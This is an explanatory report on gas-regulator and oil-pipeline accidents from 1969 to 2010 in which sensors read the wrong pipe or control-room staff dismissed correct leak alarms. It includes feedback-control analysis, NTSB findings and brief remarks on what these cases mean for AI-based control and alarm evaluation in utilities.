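# Pipeline accidents caused by wrong or misread measurements, and their lessons for AI in utilities

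## How automatic control depends on what it measures

Pipelines that carry natural gas, crude oil and fuel run largely under automatic control. Valves keep gas pressure steady under city streets, and computers send readings from distant pumps and pipes to a control room, where a few people watch for leaks and other trouble. In several accidents since 1969, this equipment worked as designed but was no longer measuring the pressure in the pipe it fed. In others, the readings were right, but people in the control room explained them away. Utilities have since begun to use machine learning to help operate the equipment and interpret the readings.

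### A loop that holds a pressure

A controller is a device or program that adjusts equipment. The university textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes its work as a cycle of sensing, computation and actuation, and gives the thermostat as a familiar example. A thermostat measures a building's temperature, compares it with a chosen temperature (the setpoint), and turns the heating on or off according to the difference (the error). This is a feedback loop because the heating changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next.

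Gas networks do the same with pressure. Gas arrives at high pressure, and a valve called a regulator lowers it to what customers need. US law, as reprinted by FindLaw, distinguishes two designs. In a low-pressure distribution system, gas in the main (the shared pipe under the street) is at practically the same pressure that the customer receives. In a high-pressure system, gas in the main is at a higher pressure and another regulator at each house lowers it, so a fault in the main rarely reaches many homes at once. Homes on a low-pressure system have no such regulator to protect them. Utilities measure these small pressures in inches of water column, the height of water that the gas can hold up in a tube. One inch is 0.0361 pounds per square inch (psi).

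*Regulator and Relief Devices*, a US guide for companies that run small gas systems, explains that in a simple regulator a spring pushes the valve open, while gas from the outlet side presses on a flexible diaphragm and pushes the valve closed. At an outlet pressure of 12 inches of water column, or 0.43 psi, the gas pushes on a diaphragm of 100 square inches, a common size, with a force of about 43 pounds. The valve rests where the spring pushes back equally hard. When people light their stoves, the outlet pressure falls, so the spring opens the valve a little and the pressure recovers. Tightening a screw compresses the spring and raises the setpoint.

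The outlet pressure reaches the diaphragm through a sensing line, a small pipe that runs from the main back to the regulator. Many small regulators have an internal passage instead. Without outlet pressure on the diaphragm, nothing closes the valve. A textbook from BCcampus notes that an uninstalled regulator stands open because the closing force comes from downstream gas. The US guide warns that a regulator in service also opens wide if its sensing line breaks. The break removes the pressure on the diaphragm, just as an empty main would.

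### When the reading comes from another pipe

Åström and Murray use separate symbols for the real physical variable and for the measured signal, and the distinction carries most of what follows. Call the actual pressure of the network *p*, the sensed pressure *y* and the setpoint *r*. The controller receives only *y*, so the error it works on is *e* = *r* − *y*. Let *u* be the opening of the valve, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and suppose that the controller moves the valve at a speed proportional to the error:

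*du/dt* = *k*(*r* − *y*)

The constant *k* expresses how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose also that customers draw gas at a steady rate and that opening the valve raises the sensed pressure in proportion, by an amount *b* for each unit of opening. Then *dy/dt* = *b* *du/dt*, and the error follows

*de/dt* = −*bk* *e*

As long as the sensing line is connected to the network, *y* equals *p*, *b* is positive, and the error decays exponentially. This works without anyone knowing *b* precisely, which is why a spring and a rubber disc can hold a neighborhood's pressure steady for decades.

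Suppose a construction crew closes off the length of main that holds the sensing line, while customers keep receiving gas through a new pipe. The valve no longer affects *y*, so *b* is zero. As the gas left in the closed-off pipe escapes or burns, *y* falls towards zero, and the error grows to the full value of *r* and stays there. No choice of *k* changes this, because the product of *k* and *b* is always zero. The valve, however, keeps opening. If *k* is 1 percent of full travel per second for each inch of error, a reading of zero gives an error of 12 inches, and the valve opens by 12 percent of its travel every second. Starting from 30 percent open, it is fully open in about six seconds. Doubling *k*, which would make the controller respond faster and perhaps work better in ordinary service, shortens this to about three seconds.

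Åström and Murray note that once the valve is at its limit, the system runs without feedback. Controllers that add up past errors then also suffer from windup, in which the sum keeps growing while the valve can open no further, and holds the valve open for some time after the reading has recovered.

The mistake is grave because the supply pressure is far higher than household appliances are meant to receive. In the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts, where a sensing line on an abandoned main led to fires and explosions in 2018, the stations cut gas from about 75 psi to 12 inches of water column (0.43 psi), according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). A wide-open valve therefore connects appliances to a supply at about 170 times the intended pressure. How close the network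 gets to that maximum depends on the valve's capacity, the network's size and how fast gas escapes. But a much smaller rise can burn houses. In Burlington, Iowa, in 1969, a four- to fivefold rise destroyed six.

A control program, unlike a spring-operated regulator, can record its own valve movements. It could therefore detect that it had opened the valve a long way without the pressure reading rising, which may mean the reading is wrong. This evidence is ambiguous at first, because the reading also falls when demand surges or a main breaks.

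### Why a second regulator may not help

Designers of gas regulator stations expect regulators to fail, so they usually put two in series. The worker regulator normally controls the pressure. The monitor regulator has a slightly higher setpoint, say 14 inches, and stays wide open because the pressure is normally below that. If dirt jams the worker open, the pressure climbs to 14 inches and the monitor takes over.

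If both sensing lines are on the same dead pipe, neither regulator limits the pressure. The worker has an error of 12 inches and opens fully. The monitor has an error of 14 inches, so it stays as open as it already was. It would start to close only at a reading above 14, which cannot come from a dead pipe. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event disables both a device and its backup. Suppose each regulator has one chance in a thousand of sticking open in a given year. If the two fail independently, both will stick in about one year in a million. But the risk for the pair rises to about one in a thousand if both rely on a single reading that has one chance in a thousand of being lost.

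*Regulator and Relief Devices* describes two alternatives to the monitor. A relief valve vents excess gas into the air, and people notice the noise and smell. It has to be large enough for the worst case, and some sites have no safe place to vent. An automatic shutoff valve closes completely and stays closed until somebody resets it. The guide suggests that gas companies have made little use of shutoff valves because they want to keep customers supplied. A monitor keeps them supplied and loses no gas, but the guide identifies its weakness as giving hardly any warning, since the only sign that it has taken over is a small rise in pressure.

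Either alternative can serve as independent protection, meaning a safety device that has its own sensor and means of acting and still works when the normal controller fails. Being a separate machine does not by itself make either one independent. For example, a shutoff valve whose sensing line ends in the same abandoned main would also sense zero pressure and stay open.

### Four faults that look alike on a screen

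Readings can be wrong for several reasons, and a fix for one may be useless against another. A broken sensor drops to zero, jumps to the top of its scale or freezes. The first two failures are easy to notice, but a gauge frozen at 12 inches looks like one measuring steady conditions. A spare sensor handles most of these failures.

Drift is harder to spot because feedback hides it. If a sensor has drifted to read one inch low, the controller still brings the reading to 12, so the screen shows 12 and an error of zero while the pipe is at 13. The controller moves the pipe off target by the full amount of the sensor's error. Comparing the sensor with a freshly calibrated gauge reveals the drift.

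An accurate sensor can also mislead a control system if it is attached to the wrong place, and calibration does not reveal this problem. After the Merrimack Valley accident, investigators had the regulators tested, and the NTSB found that they functioned as designed. The failure was in a proxy measurement, a reading that stands in for the quantity that matters. In this case, the pressure at one tapping point stood in for the pressure of a whole network. A proxy can become wrong without any change in the instrument, when somebody closes a valve or cuts a pipe between the sensor and the place its reading is meant to represent. Even a short distance between the two can matter. Emerson's *How Does a Direct Operated Pressure Regulator Work*, a manufacturer's explanation, describes regulators that sense the pressure inside their own body, where gas moves fastest and pressure is lowest. As demand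 grows, that reading falls further below the pressure of the gas on its way to the house, and the regulator opens more than it should.

Finally, the reading may be correct and the person may draw the wrong conclusion. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), during a 1996 pipeline leak near Gramercy, Louisiana, an alarm indicated that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it. The alarm came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the person on duty did not read it to the end and misinterpreted it. A better sensor would not have helped, because the reading was correct. Sensor validation, which checks a reading against other measurements or physical laws, is a remedy for the first three faults. For this one, it can at most give the person better reason to believe what is on the screen.

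### The control room, and three jobs for automation

People see a pipeline's readings through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The federal definition, in eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline*, covers computer systems that collect and display information about a pipeline and may also be able to send commands back. According to *Remote Control Centers*, a fact sheet from PHMSA, the US agency for pipeline safety, units in the field convert pressures, temperatures and flows to digital form and transmit them, for example every 5 or 15 seconds or whenever a value changes. US rules call the person at the screen a "controller", but engineers use that word for a device, so "control-room operator" is clearer.

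An alarm is a sound or visible signal that a value has left the limits set by the company. NTSB explains that designers choose these limits so that almost every real emergency triggers an alarm, and they accept some false alarms as a result. Liquid pipelines also use leak-detection software, which compares measured flows and pressures with those expected of an intact line. If 1,000 barrels went in during an hour and 980 came out, 20 are missing. They may have leaked, they may still be in the pipe, which holds slightly more liquid when its pressure rises, or one of the two meters may be off. The alarm is an inference from several readings, and it can be wrong even when every reading is right. The software is useful but not dependable. In the accident figures that NTSB reviewed, 16 of the pipelines with leaks above 50,000 gallons had it, and it was the first to detect the leak in six of those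 cases.

Automation in a utility can therefore do three jobs. It can act, as a regulator does, raise an alarm and leave the response to someone else, or advise by interpreting the readings and recommending what to do. Control-room staff divide their work in a similar way. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety: Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) describes some who operate equipment through SCADA themselves and others who alert colleagues to do it.

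How a wrong reading causes harm depends on whether the system acts, raises alarms or gives advice. A system that acts can open a valve fully before anyone has looked at a screen. An alarm causes harm only if a person ignores it or wrongly obeys it. Bad advice also has to pass through a person, but it comes with an explanation ("probably a faulty meter") that a tired control-room operator may welcome. In all three cases, someone may be able to override the system by setting aside what it does or recommends. A system's job can also change easily. Leak-detection software that raises alarms becomes a system that acts once a company connects its output to a shutoff valve.

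### What accident reports can prove

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from official investigations. Investigators recover and test the equipment, read the logs and interview the crew, and they can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a particular chain of events took place. One well-documented case is enough to show that two regulators in good working order can fail together.

The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined 13 accidents from 1992 to 2004 and found that some aspect of SCADA had made ten of them worse. This does not show how often SCADA makes leaks worse in general, because the sample contained only accidents that the agency had chosen to investigate. Leaks that a control room caught within a minute and that harmed nobody were unlikely to be included.

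The record of one gas company gives an idea of what accident investigations leave out. NiSource, the owner of the Merrimack Valley network, had 732 low-pressure systems. In the 15 years before NTSB reported on the 2018 accident, the company had four other overpressure events and one near miss, none of which the agency had investigated. If the number of systems stayed the same and the list is complete, neither of which is certain, five events in 15 years is about one for every 2,200 years of operation of a single system. Only the 2018 accident came from a lost pressure reading. Debris and crew mistakes caused the other four. The near miss happened in Frankfort, Kentucky, in 2014, when a crew digging for a leak narrowly missed a one-inch sensing line, did not know what it was, and telephoned to ask.

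Good decisions are recorded even less often. The company in the Gramercy accident received 150 to 200 leak alarms a day before it revised its system, and still received 60 a day afterwards. Its control-room operators must have been right to dismiss nearly all of them, but no agency writes a report on an alarm that somebody correctly ignored. Accident reports cover the exceptions, so they make dismissing an alarm look more foolish than it was at the time. Gaps in official data can also make a possible cause look irrelevant. A federal agency once searched its accident database and stated that fatigue was not a factor in pipeline accidents. NTSB pointed out that the reporting form had no question about working hours.

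The lessons for AI are also limited because none of the systems in these accidents was a learned controller, whose behavior comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The algebra for the dead pipe applies to any controller that responds only to the error, learned or not. A learned controller that also receives flows, other pressures and its own past valve movements has the information to do better. Accident reports cannot settle whether it would use that information, which depends on whether its training included a sensing line on the wrong pipe.

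## Gas regulators that lost the right pressure reading, 1969 to 1992

Between 1969 and 1992, the NTSB investigated seven accidents in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure mains in American towns. In two of them, at El Paso in 1977 and Centralia in 1982, the regulators opened because they had lost the pressure reading from the network they supplied. The El Paso crew did almost exactly what the dead-pipe example describes.

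### El Paso, August 1977

On August 9, 1977, a Southern Union Gas Company street crew was replacing a section of ten-inch cast-iron main downstream of a regulator station. The station had a regulator and a monitor, and reduced the gas pressure from 20 psi to 6 ounces per square inch (0.375 psi, or a little over 10 inches of water column).

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) P-77-43*, a letter to the company's president, describes the order of the work. The crew first closed two valves on the main, about 70 feet apart. To separate the section from the station, it then installed a stopple fitting, which lets workers push a plug into a pipe. It ran a two-inch bypass pipe around the plug and one of the closed valves to keep customers supplied. The sensing lines of both regulators were in the section the crew had isolated.

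Pressure in that section fell to zero, and both regulators were wide open. Gas from the 20 psi supply flowed through the bypass towards more than 750 service lines in a seven-block area, at up to 53 times the normal pressure. Pilot lights and burners flared up and set fire to nearby objects. A few people suffered minor injuries, and nobody died.

The crew heard the flow of gas increase and opened the stopple fitting, ending the overpressure after four to seven minutes. Opening the fitting would have put live gas back on the sensing lines and let the regulators close. The peak pressure is unknown, but it exceeded 12 ounces, twice the normal pressure, because the pen of a recording gauge about seven blocks away ran off its chart at that level. The two-inch bypass may have limited the damage, since its cross-section was only a twenty-fifth of the ten-inch main's. The season may also have helped,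 because few people in El Paso run a furnace in August.

Southern Union knew that the section contained the sensing lines but, according to the NTSB, apparently did not realize that isolating them would make both regulators useless. Better maps would therefore not have prevented this accident. The agency asked the company to work out how the gas system would be affected before taking any part of it out of service, and to act on the result. It addressed this recommendation only to Southern Union and referred the company to an appendix in a 1976 guide from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), so written advice on such work had existed for about a year.

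### Centralia, January 1982

In Centralia, Missouri, on January 28, 1982, a city backhoe cleaning a ditch beside a regulator station caught a three-quarter-inch steel pipe with its bucket and tore it apart. The pipe was the regulator's control line, or sensing line. With the line broken, the regulator opened wide, and gas at 47 psi entered mains that normally ran at 11 inches of water column (0.40 psi).

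Pilot flames grew and started fires in some buildings, while in others the rush of gas blew them out and unburned gas filled the rooms. Of the 167 buildings affected, 12 were total losses and 32 had moderate to heavy damage. Five people had minor injuries. Fire Engineering's *Over 100 Simultaneous Fires* describes a volunteer department of 17 men facing more than 100 fires within minutes.

The foreman had little chance of knowing about the line. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* to the city, it lay about 12 inches below the bottom of the ditch, and he had cleaned the same ditch with the same type of machine two years earlier without trouble. Nobody had given him a map or marked the line. City officials had not notified the gas company because they did not regard ditch cleaning as excavation, although state law did. The company's records were so poor that its staff would have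 struggled to mark the right spot even if the city had called.

Unlike El Paso, Centralia had a relief valve with its own sensing line, the kind of independent protection needed when a regulator loses its pressure reading, but the valve was shut off. In *Safety Recommendation(s) P-82-30* (1982), a letter to the American Gas Association, the NTSB traced this to an inspection on September 8, 1981. The inspection form recorded that the valve was off, and no later entry showed that anyone had turned it back on. The serviceman said he had told his supervisor. Over the previous five years, inspectors had sometimes found the valve off and sometimes not checked it, and the company had filed their reports without reviewing them.

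The NTSB concluded that a working relief valve would have prevented the accident. Investigators tested the valve in place and it opened at its setpoint, which is good evidence that it would have opened on the day of the accident. To vent all the gas that a wide-open regulator let through, the valve and its vent pipe also had to be large enough. Investigators found debris in the vent pipe before the test.

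The company also could not detect the accident remotely, because its dispatching center in Moberly, though staffed around the clock, received no pressure readings from Centralia's four regulator stations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) P-82-32 through -36* (1982), addressed to the Missouri Power and Light Company, describes two signals that a dispatcher would have received with remote monitoring. Pressure jumped in the low-pressure mains and dropped from 47 to 40 psi on the supply side. Together, these readings would have distinguished a regulator stuck open from a surge in demand, which lowers pressure on both sides. NTSB had already recommended alarms to the company after a January 1981 explosion in Mexico, Missouri. There, a chart in a service center had recorded the extra flow from a failed pipe joint, but nobody was on duty to see it.

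An alarm would have shortened the Centralia accident but could not have prevented it. In East Boston the following year, a dispatcher did receive an alarm when pressure rose sharply, but crews still had to search for the source, and residents were already calling the fire department.

After Centralia, the agency made ten recommendations:

- It urged the American Gas Association to have member companies check that their relief valves and other overpressure protection worked.
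- In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) P-82-31* (1982), it asked the federal department responsible for pipelines to have inspectors check relief valves and the protection of control lines against digging.
- It asked Missouri Power and Light to review inspection records, inspect all its regulator stations, correct its maps, support a notification system for digging, and send readings and alarms from Centralia to Moberly.
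- It asked the city to notify utilities before digging and to have its machine operators find out first where the buried lines were.
- In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* to Missouri's governor and Public Service Commission, it asked them to encourage a statewide system in which one telephone call alerts every participating owner of buried pipes and cables. Such systems already operated in 44 states.

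Most of these measures would make a broken control line less likely or less harmful. None dealt with planned work on the main whose pressure a regulator senses, though such work had caused El Paso's regulators to lose their pressure reading less than five years earlier.

### Five accidents with other mechanisms

In the other five accidents, high-pressure gas got in without the regulators losing their reading first.

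| Accident | How high-pressure gas entered | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gary, Indiana, June 1969 | An employee mistakenly opened a valve between a 20 psi system and a 0.25 psi system, and the pressure broke a regulator's diaphragm | 7 houses destroyed, 14 people injured |
| Burlington, Iowa, November 1969 | A bulldozer damaged the worker regulator, and the monitor held the pressure only partly | 6 houses destroyed, 42 damaged |
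| Mansfield, Ohio, May 1978 | A crew mistook a low-pressure main for a high-pressure one and joined the two systems | 16 houses damaged |
| East Boston, Massachusetts, September 1983 | Water from a broken main flooded a regulator and held its valve open | A restaurant and 2 homes destroyed |
| Chicago, Illinois, January 1992 | Gas at 10 psi entered during routine maintenance of a monitor regulator | 4 people killed, 4 injured |

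Burlington came closest to being a third case of a lost reading. A 70,000-pound bulldozer partly collapsed the steel covers of the regulator pit and bent the sensing lines, but the lines still held pressure. The NTSB's accounts of the damage to houses differ. *Low-Pressure Natural Gas Distribution System, Burlington, Iowa, November 6, 1969* (1970) lists ten with major interior damage, while the agency's later summary lists six destroyed.

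In 2019, the NTSB reviewed all seven accidents and grouped them mainly by what had started them. It classed Gary, Mansfield and Chicago as operator error, and Centralia, Burlington and East Boston as damage by outside forces. It treated El Paso separately, as a nearly identical forerunner of the 2018 Merrimack Valley accident. But the NTSB also explained that Centralia's regulator opened because it no longer sensed the system's pressure. If the accidents are grouped by what the regulator did and why, Centralia belongs with El Paso, and two of the seven came from a lost pressure reading.

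It was reasonable to classify Centralia as an excavation accident. In 1983 the NTSB counted 58 reports it had issued on major pipeline accidents since 1969, and excavation equipment had directly caused 21 of those accidents. A company that wanted fewer accidents overall would sensibly start with its digging notices. But these notices protect against only one of the ways a regulator can lose its pressure reading, and an engineer who classified Centralia as a backhoe accident would have had no reason to think of it when planning to replace a main.

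### What the rules required of a backup

Federal law already required protection against a failed regulator. eCFR's *§ 192.195 Protection against accidental overpressuring* requires a device to relieve or limit pressure on any pipeline where a failure of pressure control could push the pressure above the permitted maximum. At stations that feed local networks, section 192.199(g) also requires designers and installers to guard against "any single incident" that could affect both the regulator and its protective device. The examples in the rule are a vault explosion and vehicle damage.

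Taken literally, "any single incident" includes closing two valves and plugging a main, but the rule's two examples are both sudden, violent events at the station itself. At El Paso the company's own crew did planned work on the main, and nothing broke. The rule also concerns how a station is "designed and installed", so a station can pass inspection when it opens and lose its protection years later, when somebody changes the pipes around it without touching either regulator.

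ASME's design code for gas piping, which the NTSB quoted from its 2012 edition, came closer to addressing the problem. Its paragraph on control lines requires protection against falling objects, digging and other foreseeable causes of damage, and says that damage to any one line must not disable both the regulator and its backup. Two separate lines could meet that condition even if both were connected to the same length of main. At El Paso, pressure control failed without either line breaking, because both accurately transmitted the pressure of a pipe that no longer supplied anyone.

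Officials later interpreted the federal rule as requiring a regulator and its protective device to be physically separate. In a 1972 report on an Equitable Gas accident, in which six workers suffocated in a regulator vault, the NTSB asked the government to clarify that the two devices must be apart "by distance, barrier, or separate housing". The next year, in a letter published as PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #PI-73-007*, the federal Office of Pipeline Safety told Pennsylvania's utility commission that a regulator and protective device less than three feet apart in one vault would not comply. More than two decades later, in PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #PI-96-004*, the office rejected a regulator with overpressure protection built into the same body, again because one explosion or vehicle might disable both.

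These decisions made stations safer against explosions and trucks but did nothing about sensing lines that end in the same length of main.

In December 1969, in its recommendations after Gary, the NTSB had already called for relief devices on low-pressure systems exposed to high-pressure gas, or automatic shutoff devices where venting would be dangerous. But it exempted systems fed through a regulator station that had a "suitable device" against overpressure. El Paso's station would probably have been exempt because it had a monitor regulator. The exemption reflected confidence in monitors, although Burlington's had failed to hold the pressure four weeks before the recommendations.

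The NTSB also recognized early that planned work needed its own review. *Low Pressure Natural Gas Distribution System*, its account of the Gary accident, blamed the lack of a written plan and of a systematic hazard review, which could have shown that a single human error might cause a catastrophe. The agency asked all gas utilities for written plans, but only for converting low-pressure systems to higher pressure. In 1972 it asked Equitable Gas for written procedures for every planned shutdown, and in 1977 it asked Southern Union to evaluate the effects of taking pipes out of service. So the advice best suited to El Paso went to individual companies, while the national rule kept explosions and vehicles as its examples.

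The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The amendment history of section 192.199, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in February 2026, lists no amendments after November 1970. The wording therefore did not change after the 1972 request to clarify it, the accidents at El Paso and Centralia, or the repeat of the El Paso accident in the Merrimack Valley.

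## Leak alarms explained away in the control room, 1991 to 2010

The regulators at El Paso and Centralia opened automatically, before anyone could look at a reading. On a long oil pipeline, people in a control room decide whether to keep pumping, so a correct reading helps only if they believe it. In March 1991, a 34-inch crude oil line ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Its owner, Lakehead Pipe Line (now Enbridge), ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. According to NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), the staff saw the pumps draw more power at 12:20 p.m. This can happen when a break downstream removes resistance and the pumps move more oil. The staff blamed column separation and a faulty instrument, and kept pumping until about 1:31 p.m. The line spilled 1.7 million gallons, which polluted a tributary of the Mississippi and cost $7.5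 million to clean up.

Column separation is a pocket of vapor in a pipeline that should be full of liquid. It forms where the pressure drops below the oil's vapor pressure, usually on high ground, and often after the pumps stop and oil drains downhill. When pumping resumes, the first oil fills the pocket, so for a while less oil leaves the line than enters it, and the pressure beyond the pocket stays low. A rupture produces the same two signs. But a pocket has a limited volume, so the pressure must recover once the pumps have filled it, while a ruptured line can keep losing oil for as long as the pumps run.

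A time limit on pumping makes use of this difference, and the company adopted one after Grand Rapids. If pressures or flows became abnormal and "a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period", control-room operators had to shut down the line, isolate it and investigate. Staff called this the 10-minute rule. But the Grand Rapids crew had believed that it did have a reason, and anyone who accepted column separation as the explanation could argue that the rule did not apply. A separate procedure extended the limit to column separation. If the crew could not restore the column within ten minutes, it had to shut down the line, and field staff had to look for a leak.

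### The study of 2005

Leaks that went unnoticed after signs of them had appeared on a screen also prompted the NTSB's 2005 study of SCADA in liquid pipelines. The NTSB reviewed 13 accidents, surveyed control centers (87 percent replied), and interviewed 69 people at 12 companies. One of the accidents was in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999. According to slides published by PHMSA, the SCADA computer stopped responding while pressure built up and ruptured the line. When the computer recovered, the control-room operator restarted the pipeline and shut it down only after a leak alarm and a report of a gasoline smell.

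The NTSB identified five areas for improvement: screen graphics, alarm management, training, fatigue and leak detection. It wanted companies to review their alarms, train staff on simulated leaks and install leak-detection software. PHMSA responded with a rule requiring companies to define the roles of control-room staff and manage their alarms, but gave them until August 2011 to write the procedures.

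Enbridge already had much of what the study recommended. It had installed leak-detection software in 1996, and its control-room operators trained on simulated leaks and column separations every year. But the simulator did not reproduce the software's alarms. Operators learned to recognize a leak from pressures and saw the alarms only at work, where the alarms usually had a harmless cause.

### A rupture during a planned shutdown

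Enbridge's Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day from Griffith, Indiana, across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. On Sunday, July 25, 2010, at 5:55 p.m., a control-room operator in Edmonton began a planned ten-hour shutdown. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that at 5:58, as he was stopping the last pumps, a corroded and cracked section of pipe split open 0.6 mile downstream of the pump station at Marshall, Michigan. Three alarms appeared almost at once, for an invalid pressure reading, low pressure at the station's inlet and an automatic shutdown of the station. The operator was stopping the Marshall pump in the same few seconds, so the automatic shutdown looked like part of the planned shutdown.

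At 6:03 the leak-detection software raised its 5-minute alarm, the most serious of three that checked for missing oil over 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours. The 5-minute alarm indicated the fastest loss, because it went off only when about 50 cubic meters (13,000 gallons) appeared to be missing over that period. Enbridge had a leak-detection analyst on every shift to interpret these alarms. He told the operator that column separation near Marshall had caused this one, and within minutes the alarm cleared by itself.

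It cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. In simplified form, the software tracked

*imbalance* = *metered inflow* − *metered outflow* − *change in the oil held in the line*

Once the pumps are off, both meters read zero even if oil is running out through a hole, because that oil passes no meter. The software then has no new flow data from which to detect a loss. The analysts' supervisor told investigators that everyone knew leak alarms cleared after a shutdown, but neither the analysts' procedures nor the control room's mentioned it. Both the operator and the colleague supervising him said they stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall when the alarm cleared.

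Enbridge's procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff when three "leak triggers" occurred together. The sudden pressure drop, the station's automatic shutdown and the leak alarm were three such triggers. The line was shutting down anyway, but the crew did not make the calls. Over the next ten hours, the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero while oil drained from a 75-mile stretch between closed valves.

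### Two restarts

A new crew took over at about 8 p.m. The incoming control-room operator said nobody had told him about the alarms, while the outgoing one said he had mentioned the leak alarm. Enbridge required them to talk at the change of shift but did not require a written record.

The new operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and had a leak alarm by 4:12. The night analyst also diagnosed column separation. After ten minutes, the pressure downstream of Marshall was still below 1 psi, and the approved procedure required a shutdown. Instead, a colleague pointed the crew to a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. Under the draft, staff restarting a line with a known column separation first estimated how long it would take to fill, and the ten minutes began only after that time had passed.

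This is reasonable if someone knows how much oil has left the line and where it went. The draft had been used only once before, on a line that staff had deliberately emptied into storage tanks. At Marshall, the shift lead (one of two people in charge of the room) had to infer the missing volume, and estimated that filling would take about 20 minutes. The draft would have allowed half an hour of pumping, counted from the restart, but the line ran for 59 minutes. Stopping after ten minutes would have limited the first restart to about 66,000 gallons, at the operator's reported rate of about 396,000 gallons an hour.

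During the restart, the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". The terminal operator later said that he had raised the possibility of a leak with the shift leads and the analyst, that the analyst had dismissed it, and that he himself had been too busy to pursue it.

At about 6:35 a.m. a shift lead telephoned the supervisor on call, who said they could either consider it a leak "or try it again". The crew restarted the line at 7:20. More alarms followed, and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 psi. The crew stopped after 32 minutes, believing the line needed more pumping power. The two restarts added 683,436 gallons, or 81 percent of the 843,444 gallons spilled.

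The day shift's control-room operator checked the previous evening's records and found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall. The night shift leads had looked back only as far as the 4 a.m. restart. At 10:16, a day shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to have someone walk along the pipeline. The manager thought a computer or instrument was more likely to be at fault, and he approved a third restart. He said that nobody had telephoned and that in such good weather people would notice a rupture and smell it.

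People had been smelling the oil for 13 hours. The first call to the local 911 center came at 9:25 p.m. on Sunday, and seven more followed. Firefighters searched for natural gas with detectors that were unlikely to respond to crude oil unless held very close to it. Neither they nor the dispatchers contacted Enbridge. The lack of calls to Enbridge was therefore weak evidence that there was no leak, because residents were calling 911 instead. An Enbridge electrician had also walked around the Marshall station and found no oil, but the break was more than half a mile away.

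At 11:17 a.m. on Monday, an employee of a local gas utility called to report oil in a creek. The control room in Edmonton began closing valves within about a minute, more than 17 hours after the rupture. Enbridge's spill plan assumed that the control room would recognize a leak and close the valves in eight minutes.

### The analyst as adviser

By 2008, Enbridge had created the analyst's position to judge whether the leak-detection software was working correctly. The NTSB concluded that the analyst became the crew's leader in practice during the night. He gave a cause for the alarms and proposed restarting with more pumping power, and the people above him accepted both.

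He reached that position in small steps. The software showed vapor in the line, which made its results unreliable because its calculations assume a line full of liquid. According to the analysts' flowchart, he should then have told the shift lead that the software showed column separation but was unreliable, and that the decision to start the line belonged to the control-room operator. The control room's procedures, written by another group, required the alarm to be classified as "valid" or "false", terms that did not appear in the flowchart. The crew could resume normal operation after a false alarm, but needed approval from a supervisor or regional management to restart after a valid one.

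The NTSB's account of the telephone call before the second restart illustrates this mismatch. The shift lead thought they should consult regional management. The supervisor asked what the procedure required, then asked the analyst what he would call the alarm. "Just call it a false alarm", the analyst replied. The shift lead read out the procedure for false alarms, which did not require them to consult regional management.

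The analyst was wrong to infer from the software's unreliability that the alarm was false. If the software cannot be trusted, its alarm is no evidence of a leak, but the line may still be leaking. The analyst also had weak grounds for calling the software unreliable. Oil lost through a rupture leaves a void in the line, which the software displays as column separation, so a rupture would itself produce the sign that led the analyst to discount the alarm.

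Each person also assumed that somebody else had checked the pressures. The analyst told investigators that checking them was the operator's job. The operator was running three other pipelines and expected the analyst and the shift leads to do it. One shift lead described himself as primarily a leader of people. The NTSB judged that the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst. Enbridge tested its control-room operators' proficiency every three years, as federal rules required, but did not require this of shift leads, analysts or supervisors.

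Deferring to the night analyst was understandable, since he had spent 20 years as a control-room operator. The evening analyst had a year and a half in the job and no earlier experience running pipelines. Both gave the same diagnosis, which suggests that their shared method was more to blame than either man's skill. According to a 2007 industry guide quoted by the NTSB, people usually worked out the cause of a leak alarm, and automatic evaluation "would be a desirable" feature. Some utilities have since given AI systems this kind of work.

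### Readings from behind closed valves

The night analyst had one good reason to distrust the software. After the Sunday shutdown, staff had closed valves at the Niles pump station, about 70 miles upstream of Marshall, for an inspection device traveling inside the pipe. The software's pressure sensors at Niles were behind those valves, so they no longer measured the pressure in the part of the line carrying oil, just as the sensing lines at El Paso no longer measured the pressure of the network.

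The analyst noticed the error in the Niles readings during the first restart and replaced them by hand. The NTSB accepted that the error had produced extra indications of column separation and made the alarms less credible. But he finished the correction at about the time the first restart ended, and the alarms came back during the second, which suggests that the Niles readings were not the whole problem. The near-zero pressures at Marshall came from Marshall's own sensors.

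### Evidence that needed no software

The simplest evidence was the pressure. Just before the rupture it was 486 psi on the downstream side of the Marshall station, and during the two restarts it never exceeded 4 psi. Low pressure is also a sign of column separation, but the terrain made that explanation unlikely. Marshall is 920 feet above sea level and the next pump station, Stockbridge, is at 950 feet. The highest ground between them, about 13 miles from Marshall, is only about 100 feet higher than Marshall.

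When the line was shut down on Sunday evening, the operator had raised the pressure held at Stockbridge from 50 to 200 psi to keep the line full. Under Enbridge's restart procedure, if pressure failed to travel along the line, staff were to suspect column separation if the holding pressure at shutdown had been too low, and to treat the problem as a confirmed leak if it had been sufficient. NTSB's investigators listed the sufficient holding pressure among the signs available to the crew.

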